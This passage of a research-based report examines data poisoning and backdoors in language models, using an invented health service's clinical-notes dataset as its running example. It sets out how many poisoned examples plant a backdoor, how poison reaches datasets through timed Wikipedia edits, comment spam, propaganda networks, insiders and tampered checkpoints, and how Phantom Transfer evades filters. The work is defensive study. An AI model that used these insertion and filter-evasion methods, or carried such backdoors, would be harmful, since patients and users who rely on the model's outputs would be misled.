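where L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger appears, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%, without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

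The researchers chose the formula's constants for illustration, so its match with the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula correctly predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the attack. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German replies disappeared. The formula also predicts that some minimum amount of poison is necessary, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists. It doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

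The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits. It misread 9.8% of the other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. This rose to 60.5% when the team added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data.

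A local dataset could easily supply the matching clean examples. If one clinic's poisoned notes carried its name, thousands of similar notes from other clinics might help a model associate the unwanted behaviour with that name. A trial model trained only on the suspect notes could appear harmless. This scenario is speculative because the language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers constructed.

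### What survives later training

A model usually goes through several stages of training, so a backdoor from an early stage has to survive the later ones. Souly and colleagues found that some backdoors do not survive. The Pythia backdoor faded slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

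Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training on 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%. A defender could do this without knowing the trigger, but would need to guess what the backdoor does.

Results also vary between models. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, then trained the models on 50 examples of refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen 4B but rose from 82% to 88% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3B.

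Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a backdoor can last through later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. This later training used worked examples, then comparisons between better and worse answers, then practice on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

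In the most effective version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any further action by the attacker. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest agent's rate had been 92.0% after the first stage of later training, so the other two stages did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, that agent's rate was only 10.5%.

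The form of the poison mattered too. Ordinary prose documents stating the link between the trigger and the command produced the 92.7% result, while sample conversations demonstrating the link produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the agent something like a factual belief. Later training teaches the agent how to respond to users but doesn't contradict that belief.

Poisoning 0.1% of the data took roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The team also did a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, and the final agent issued the command on 1.4% of test requests. This suggests that a complicated behaviour that has to survive later training may need far more than 250 documents to work reliably, although even occasional success could be useful to someone attacking a widely used agent.

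The Gaperon models extend the evidence to longer training. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a French public research project that trained French-English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The project included two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One switched English text to French and the other to German. Each backdoor used 25,600 poisoned examples, which the models saw only once. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights and 99.3% in the one with 24 billion, and the German results were similar.

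Gaperon shows that a backdoor can persist through trillions of tokens of pretraining, in larger models than Souly and colleagues trained. It used about 100 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 in their smallest successful attack, so it doesn't show that 250 would be enough at that scale. The tests also don't show whether the backdoors would survive fine-tuning. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has no good reason to assume that fine-tuning it on its own notes would remove an existing backdoor, especially if the notes are unrelated to what the backdoor does.

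### What a fixed number means for a small dataset

The invented health service has 20,000 notes. If its model needed as many poisoned examples as GPT-3.5 did, 50 to 90 bad notes would be enough to plant a simple backdoor. One busy clinician could write that many in a week or two. Those notes would make up 0.25% to 0.45% of the service's data, or 5% to 9% of a collection of 1,000 notes.

The larger share does make a reviewer more likely to find the poison. Someone who reads 200 of the 20,000 notes at random has a 39% chance of seeing at least one bad note if there are 50, and a 59% chance if there are 90. For the 13-billion-weight model's data, a random sample of 200 documents has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones, assuming documents average 1,000 tokens.

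A person can read a bad note without recognising that it is bad. Sun and colleagues had one model write their poisoned examples and another score how natural they seemed, then kept the best versions. The number lists in the German experiment contained nothing a human reader could object to.

A small dataset gives no protection in itself, since the poison worked as well in the smallest sets that Souly and colleagues tried as in the largest. Small sets may even be more vulnerable, because developers often train on them several times. Sun and colleagues made six passes through their data, so the 10 poisoned examples produced 60 exposures, which is within the range of 50 to 90 that it took to poison GPT-3.5 in a single pass. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but repetition may well reduce the number of separate notes that an attacker needs.

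### Whether backdoors cross languages

Language communities often train models on their own language mixed with larger ones, so poison in one language might affect another. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion weights, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. The researchers poisoned 1,000 examples in one language at a time, or 1.7% of the total, to make the model reply with a hateful sentence. The trigger was a short sentence translated into each test language.

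The attack nearly always worked in the poisoned language, but how well it spread to other languages depended on which language was poisoned. It spread most from Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese gave an average success rate of 71.3%, with more than 98% in English, French and several other languages. In a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a backdoor worked 99% of the time on average across 26 languages.

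Other models gave very different results. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, poisoned 3.3% of the data for a task in which models rate how offensive a sentence is. They used six languages and the same trigger in all of them. Their reported averages for the spread between languages are 71.6%, 18.4% and 13.5% for three models, but these include tests in the poisoned language itself. Separating the two using their full results gives a clearer picture:

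| Model | Success in the poisoned language (%) | Success in the other five languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 11 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75 | 1 |

Even in Gemma, the poison spread more easily from some languages than from others. Poisoning the English data changed the ratings of 93% of Hindi sentences containing the trigger, while poisoning the Hindi data affected fewer than 2% of sentences in any other language. Beniwal and colleagues think that the model's design and each language's share of the pretraining data explain most of the variation. If so, poisoned English data might affect a small language more than poisoned data in that language would affect English, but results from one model and six widely spoken languages are weak evidence for this.

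Li and colleagues repeated a simplified version of the BLOOM experiment on models with 1 to 4 billion weights and found that the backdoor did not spread between languages. Size may be part of the reason, since He and colleagues found that more capable models were more vulnerable. But size can't fully explain the result, because Gemma and Aya are similar in size and behaved quite differently. An organisation that needs to know how its own model behaves could use one language to plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy, then try the trigger in other languages.

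## How can poisoned data get into a local dataset?

If a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, the attacker's main difficulty is getting them into the training data. Anyone can publish on the open web, which supplies much of the text for models for small languages and most of the pretraining data for the open-weight models that hospitals build on. Few people can write to a hospital's records, but they need no technical skill to do it.

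### Expired web addresses and timed edits

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do so. The first targets image collections that are published as lists of web addresses and captions, leaving users to download the pictures. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name can put a new picture at the old address. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 pictures. The captions stay the same, so the buyer controls only the picture in each example.

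The second method targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the program that makes them copies articles in a published order. An attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach an article and edit the text just beforehand. The snapshot then keeps the false text after volunteers have removed it from the site. An edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set, because volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average. In a small-language edition with few active editors, the false text might stay up long enough that timing wouldn't matter, though Carlini and colleagues did not claim this.

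At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets the team studied have since adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original file. These checks detect a picture that has been swapped, but not a page that was already false when the maintainer first indexed it.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack by implanting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. They found that poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to produce harmful models. The simulation did not test how easily an attacker could get misinformation into the dataset.

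### Comments on other people's websites

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in training data. The researchers assumed an attacker would use software to post comments widely, without knowing which pages a developer would collect. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and looked for comment sections. In saved copies of the pages that had them, they replaced real comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the published filters used to build the Dolma 3 training dataset.

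| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages. The overall chance per page is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. About 23% of the pages with comment sections accept posts without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try more than 800,000 pages to place the same number of comments.

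The target of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who used much longer ones. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as their experiment. The comments would also usually be on pages about something else. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

Comments may be better suited to spreading claims than to planting gibberish or trigger strings, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but a plain statement that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The team found no text advertisements among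 more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages.

The team also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short exchanges favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, 19.0 percentage points more than a clean model. With 0.001% poisoned, the difference was still 11.2 points. By a rough calculation, the smaller amount equals about 10,000 comments, and an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many.

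Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, then reduced the bias from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. When the poison had no labels marking questions and answers, and so looked most like ordinary comments, the largest model kept none of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for their backdoor, which larger agents retained better. A mild preference between car makers may be easier to remove than a command tied to a specific trigger.

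These estimates come from saved pages and one set of filters. Graf and colleagues did not post comments on live websites, where spam protection might block many of them, and large AI companies may collect and filter pages differently.

Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could more easily saturate the web in a small language. They did not measure this, and their filters discarded pages that weren't in English. The argument seems stronger for planting claims than for planting backdoors. If only a few dozen honest pages discuss a local politician, a few thousand comments could make up most of the training data about that person. For backdoors, however, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the data, and a small language has fewer pages to post on.

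### The Pravda network

State propaganda is the clearest evidence that people outside laboratories are trying to influence AI models through the web. The Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material on hundreds of websites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2025) reports that the network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, mostly through machine translation. Euronews (2026) reported a count of 370 sites, 286 of them active in April 2026. Links from other sites make the articles look more trustworthy. ISD's *Link by link* found that roughly 900 sites had linked to the articles within a year, and that just over 80% of the citations it reviewed treated them as credible.

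Other Russian projects have had similar aims. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The firm planned Wikipedia-like sites about Armenian politics and roughly 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the Armenian sites went up before their hosting company blocked them.

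Researchers disagree about how much of this material chatbots repeat and how it reaches them. A model could learn it during training, or a chatbot could find it through a web search while answering a question. For a local dataset, only the training route is poisoning in the strict sense. A chatbot's operator can block a website from the chatbot's searches but cannot easily remove what a model has learned.

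Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) began the argument with *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Working for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, they reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much lower rates. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, and of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that repeated a claim to debunk it.

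Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about data voids, such as a supposed Russian capture of a village, which no mainstream outlet had reported. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) tested five models and found much lower rates than earlier small studies suggested, especially for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

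Chatbots also cite the Pravda network in smaller languages. NORDIS, a Nordic group that studies disinformation, found popular chatbots linking to Pravda sites in Finnish, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian without warning users what they were. Such citations are good evidence of live search, but they don't rule out an effect through training as well. A shortage of reliable pages on a subject affects both what a search engine can find and what a model can learn.

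There is still no direct evidence that the Pravda network has influenced training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested the model on older propaganda. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT, the model completed the rest almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

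The site could still have had an influence despite that second result, since a model can learn a claim without memorising its wording. DFRLab also argues that only a full retraining can remove poison from a model's weights. That seems too strong, because later training greatly weakened some of the backdoors and biases in the experiments by Souly, Graf and their colleagues.

### State media and deliberate sabotage

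The best evidence that propaganda influences models through their training data comes from ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, matched text from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on such material. After training on 6,400 documents, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time.

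The team also asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. The cross-country pattern is only a correlation, but given the training experiment as well, press control probably affects models' answers through their training data.

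State propaganda can get into a model without anyone attacking it, since state newspapers mainly write for human readers. The finding matters for communities that build their own models because many of them, like Waight and colleagues, continue training an existing model on local text. If the government controls most of the press, a faithful collection of local writing will contain its propaganda.

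Website owners can also feed poisoned data to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project that opened in January 2026 and supplies links to computer code full of logic errors. Sympathetic owners hide the links in their pages for crawlers to follow. The organisers, who reportedly work for large American AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. At launch, nobody knew how many sites would join or whether developers would filter the code out. A small team that crawls the web with basic filters could collect the code by accident, even though Poison Fountain is not aimed at local projects.

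### Downloaded datasets and models

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or model doesn't need access to the victim's systems. The dataset or model only has to look useful enough for someone to download it. The seller of a commercial dataset, or anyone who handled it earlier, can also alter it without that access.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The attacks can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer. An agent with permission to run commands makes this much easier than a model that only summarises notes.

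An attacker can tamper with a model's weights without using any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, a model's small computing units, could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. Tampering can also be cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

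The code that comes with a model is another danger. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attacker publishes a model whose loading code contains hidden instructions. When an organisation downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, these instructions run during training. Once the model is in service, the attacker queries it to recover secrets from the private data. The attack works even if the organisation does all its training on its own machines.

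These are demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have attacked AI software too. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents had appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for software development tools. The attack did not touch training data, but someone with a stolen cloud login might well be able to change a dataset stored there.

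Organisations without enough local text may also add text written by another model. This text could pass on an unwanted trait through subliminal learning, as in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

### Labellers and contractors

A labeller can poison a dataset using only the access the job provides. If ten people split the invented health service's 20,000 notes evenly, each writes 2,000 summaries. The 50 to 90 bad examples that were enough to poison GPT-3.5 would be 2.5% to 4.5% of one person's work, and a supervisor could easily mistake them for careless errors.

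The dishonest labeller can't insert a trigger into the notes but can pick a phrase that already appears in them, such as the name of a drug, and leave out the drug's side effects every time. How well this works probably depends on who else labels notes containing the phrase. If 600 notes mention the drug and the service divides them at random among ten people, the dishonest labeller gets about 60. The other nine label about 540 notes correctly, which trains the model to include the side effects. If the trigger is a clinic's name and the dishonest labeller handles every note from that clinic, the dataset has no correct examples containing the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, 100 correct examples greatly weakened a backdoor, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

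Contractors who clean or convert the data can do more damage than labellers, because they can change both the notes and the summaries. There seems to be little public evidence of labellers or contractors deliberately poisoning a model, but poisoning would be hard to tell from poor work, and an employer that discovered it would have reasons not to disclose it.

### Staff who can write to the records

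Clinicians can put a trigger and false advice into the same note. They know which phrases would look natural and which of their colleagues' notes are likely to go into the training data. The record system would log each entry as ordinary work by an authorised user. An outsider with a stolen login could do the same, though entries in the name of someone on leave might attract attention.

A bad note added to the records may not end up in the training set. A service might leave out some departments or very short documents, as the Norwegian project did. An insider who doesn't know the selection rules would have to write extra bad notes to be sure enough were included. If the service trains on a random tenth of its notes, getting 50 into the set would take about 500. An engineer who prepares the final training file could add all 50 directly in an afternoon.

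Concern about clinical insiders rests mainly on laboratory experiments and imagined scenarios like those Abtahi and colleagues describe. A real insider would need a motive, such as a grudge or a payment from a drug company. They would also have to accept that the poisoned notes might harm patients before any model learned from them, because other doctors read them too.

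## Can poisoned data be detected or made harmless?

No known method catches every poisoned example. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the defences into those used before, during and after training. A developer can filter the data beforehand, limit the effect of any one example during training, or test the finished model. The invented health service could do all three with its own notes, but it can only test the open-weight model it starts from, because somebody else has already trained it.

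### Looking for outliers

A filter can look for examples that differ from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a way to look for them in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its answer. A classifier with a backdoor has to recognise the trigger, so the trigger strongly affects the representation of any picture that contains it.

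The team trained a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, they found the direction in which the classifier's representations of the pictures varied most, removed the pictures furthest out along it, and retrained from scratch. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 small pictures for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned pictures, the first classifier misread more than 90% of test pictures containing the trigger. The retrained classifier's error rate on those pictures was within 1% of a clean model's.

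Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let σ² be the largest variance of either the clean or the poisoned representations in any direction. The method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.25%, which is 50 bad notes in 20,000, they must be about 49σ apart. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the condition is much harder to meet when poison is rare.

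Attackers can also make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was set to flag 135 pictures in each set, but in most sets it found none of the poisoned ones.

The method needs labels to sort the examples into groups, and chatbot training text usually has none. Researchers are still adapting it to models that work with computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). Newer filters for language models often use another language model to read the examples.

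### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that survived every filter they tried. They had a "teacher" model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, answer ordinary requests briefly while under a hidden instruction to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the chosen subject, using about 100 search patterns and a language model that rated each answer three times. The remaining data looked like ordinary short answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

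Four models were fine-tuned on these answers, and each was asked 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Over 32 training runs, the models named the chosen subject 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean short answers. This is a form of subliminal learning, but the trait also passed between unrelated models, such as from Gemma to GPT-4.1.

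The team tried 11 defences, including a baseline that removed 10% of the data at random. They tested six of the 11 on all four models and all four subjects. The "informed" versions used information that no real defender would have. The informed word filter could compare the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the informed judge had a full description of the attack, including its subject.

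| Defence | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| Remove 10% at random | 55.7 |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words | 51.6 |
| The same, informed | 52.8 |
| Remove examples that a language model judges suspicious | 53.3 |
| The same, informed | 47.7 |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | 35.9 |

None of the four filters flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the uninformed versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean ones. But the same two methods work against poison that is visible in the text. They caught every example in a conventional attack that used the odd word "BadMagick" as its trigger.

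The team tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four looked for outliers in representations, including the method from 2018. After filtering with that method, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on average, compared with 60% after removing data at random. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four subjects. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the others still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

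Paraphrasing worked best, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time. Paraphrasing would also be risky for clinical notes, since it can change a dose or drop a negation.

The attack is less of a threat to a hospital than these numbers suggest, because in the main experiments the teacher wrote the whole dataset. The attack also depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. When 40% of the data was poisoned, it worked about as well in a dataset of 5,000 examples as in one of 10,000. A clinician who adds 50 notes to 20,000 probably couldn't use this method, but a company that sells synthetic training text could.

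Such a seller could also add a trigger. In another experiment, half of 50,000 examples were poisoned so that mentioning Reagan made models favour Catholicism. That backdoor also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

### Why reading one example at a time can fail

A poisoned dataset may contain no bad examples, only a slight bias in one direction. Suppose an honest writer uses a certain phrase in 10% of answers and a poisoned teacher uses it in 12%. Finding the phrase in one answer is almost no evidence of poisoning. But in 10,000 answers, the honest writer would use it about 1,000 times, give or take 30, and the teacher about 1,200 times. A count over the whole dataset would reveal the difference, but only to someone who knew which phrase to count and how common it should be.

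A model can pick up such a bias without anyone choosing a phrase, because every training example shifts it slightly and the shifts add up. Even a defender who finds the bias can't tell which answers to delete, since an honest writer might have written any of them. In the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the harm also depended on clean examples, so judging only the poisoned ones would have missed it.

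Filters can fail even when the poisoned examples are a small and distinct group. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The poisoned examples read like normal questions and answers. Most of the filters found none of them, and even the best filter missed most of them.

Automated reviewers are better at finding harmful data when they review the whole dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent that sampled only a few examples tended to miss a small amount of harmful data hidden in a large set. It found the data once it could summarise the whole dataset in stages. Subliminal learning remained much harder to detect from the data alone.

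### Splitting the data and taking a vote

If a developer can't find the poison, limiting its influence may be enough. Differential privacy is one way to do this. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a simpler one that gives an exact guarantee for each prediction.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to choose a diagnosis code for each note. It splits its training notes into 50 parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and uses the code that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each note to a part using only the note's own contents, so an attacker who adds notes can't change which parts the other notes go to.

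Say that 38 classifiers vote for pneumonia and 12 for bronchitis. A poisoned note that someone adds goes into a single part, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from pneumonia to bronchitis, the lead of 26 shrinks by two. After 12 such notes the result is 26 to 24, and after 13 it is 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever label comes first in a fixed list. Pneumonia therefore withstands 13 poisoned notes if it comes first and 12 if bronchitis does. In general, the number is

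ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two codes, the hospital takes the smallest result over all the rivals.

Altering a note counts as two changes because it removes a note from one part and may add one to another, so the guarantee covers only six altered notes. If the attacker can change only the labels, the hospital can assign notes by their text alone, so each false label affects only one part. The same vote then withstands 12 or 13 false labels.

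The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned notes contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't change the result if no training data were poisoned. A unanimous vote of 50 classifiers withstands at most 25 added notes, but GPT-3.5 learned a simple backdoor from 50 to 90 notes. Withstanding 90 would take a unanimous vote of at least 180 classifiers.

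Splitting the data reduces accuracy most when the dataset is small. With 2,000 notes, each of 50 classifiers learns from only 40, and each of 180 classifiers learns from about 11. The problem is worst for rare conditions. If 20 of the 2,000 notes concern a particular disease, at least 30 of the 50 classifiers would have no example of it to learn from, so the vote would almost always go to something else.

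Levine and Feizi's guarantees depend heavily on the task. For handwritten digits, which a classifier can learn from few examples, the classification of at least half of the test images withstood the addition or removal of more than 500 training images. For CIFAR-10, at least half withstood nine such changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from the data.

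Starting each classifier from a pretrained model would reduce the amount of data it needs. But a backdoor in the pretrained model would be in all 50 classifiers, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. Voting also needs a fixed set of answers, so it could work for diagnosis codes but not for summaries of a patient's history, because each model would write a different one.

### Testing the finished model

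*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for downloaded models that needs only the model's files. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the scanner exploits this.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text from there under 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned data. The scanner collects recurring fragments and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model's attention to the trigger is unusual compared with its attention to the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's answers.

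The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging but imprecise, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 20. A false alarm does little harm, though, since it comes with a suspected trigger that someone can type in and check.

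The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends it as one of several layers of defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorised poison in a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The paper's own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then gives an investigator a ranked list of prompts on which the two still differ.

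Other detectors need different kinds of access:

- **The weights and the original model.** Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a token that fine-tuning has affected unusually strongly, compared with a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. The method named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test, it flagged none of six clean models after an adjustment for the size of the weight changes, and two before. The models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could hide from it without weakening the backdoor.
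- **Queries only.** *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back in as its next prompt. This set off a backdoor in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models. If false alarms were independent, 200 rounds on one clean model would produce at least one about 29% of the time.

Khilar's method suits an organisation that wants to know how training on its own notes changed a model. It can't find a backdoor already in the original model, because it examines only the changes. These studies used at most 13 clean models per test, too few to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own result, which was no false alarms on six clean models tuned for conversation.

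The tests may also be too easy. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran competitions between backdoor detectors. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the four best detectors in one language-model round scored perfectly when every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing, though detectors in an earlier question-answering round lost much less accuracy. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the official test set for the language-model round held only 12 models.

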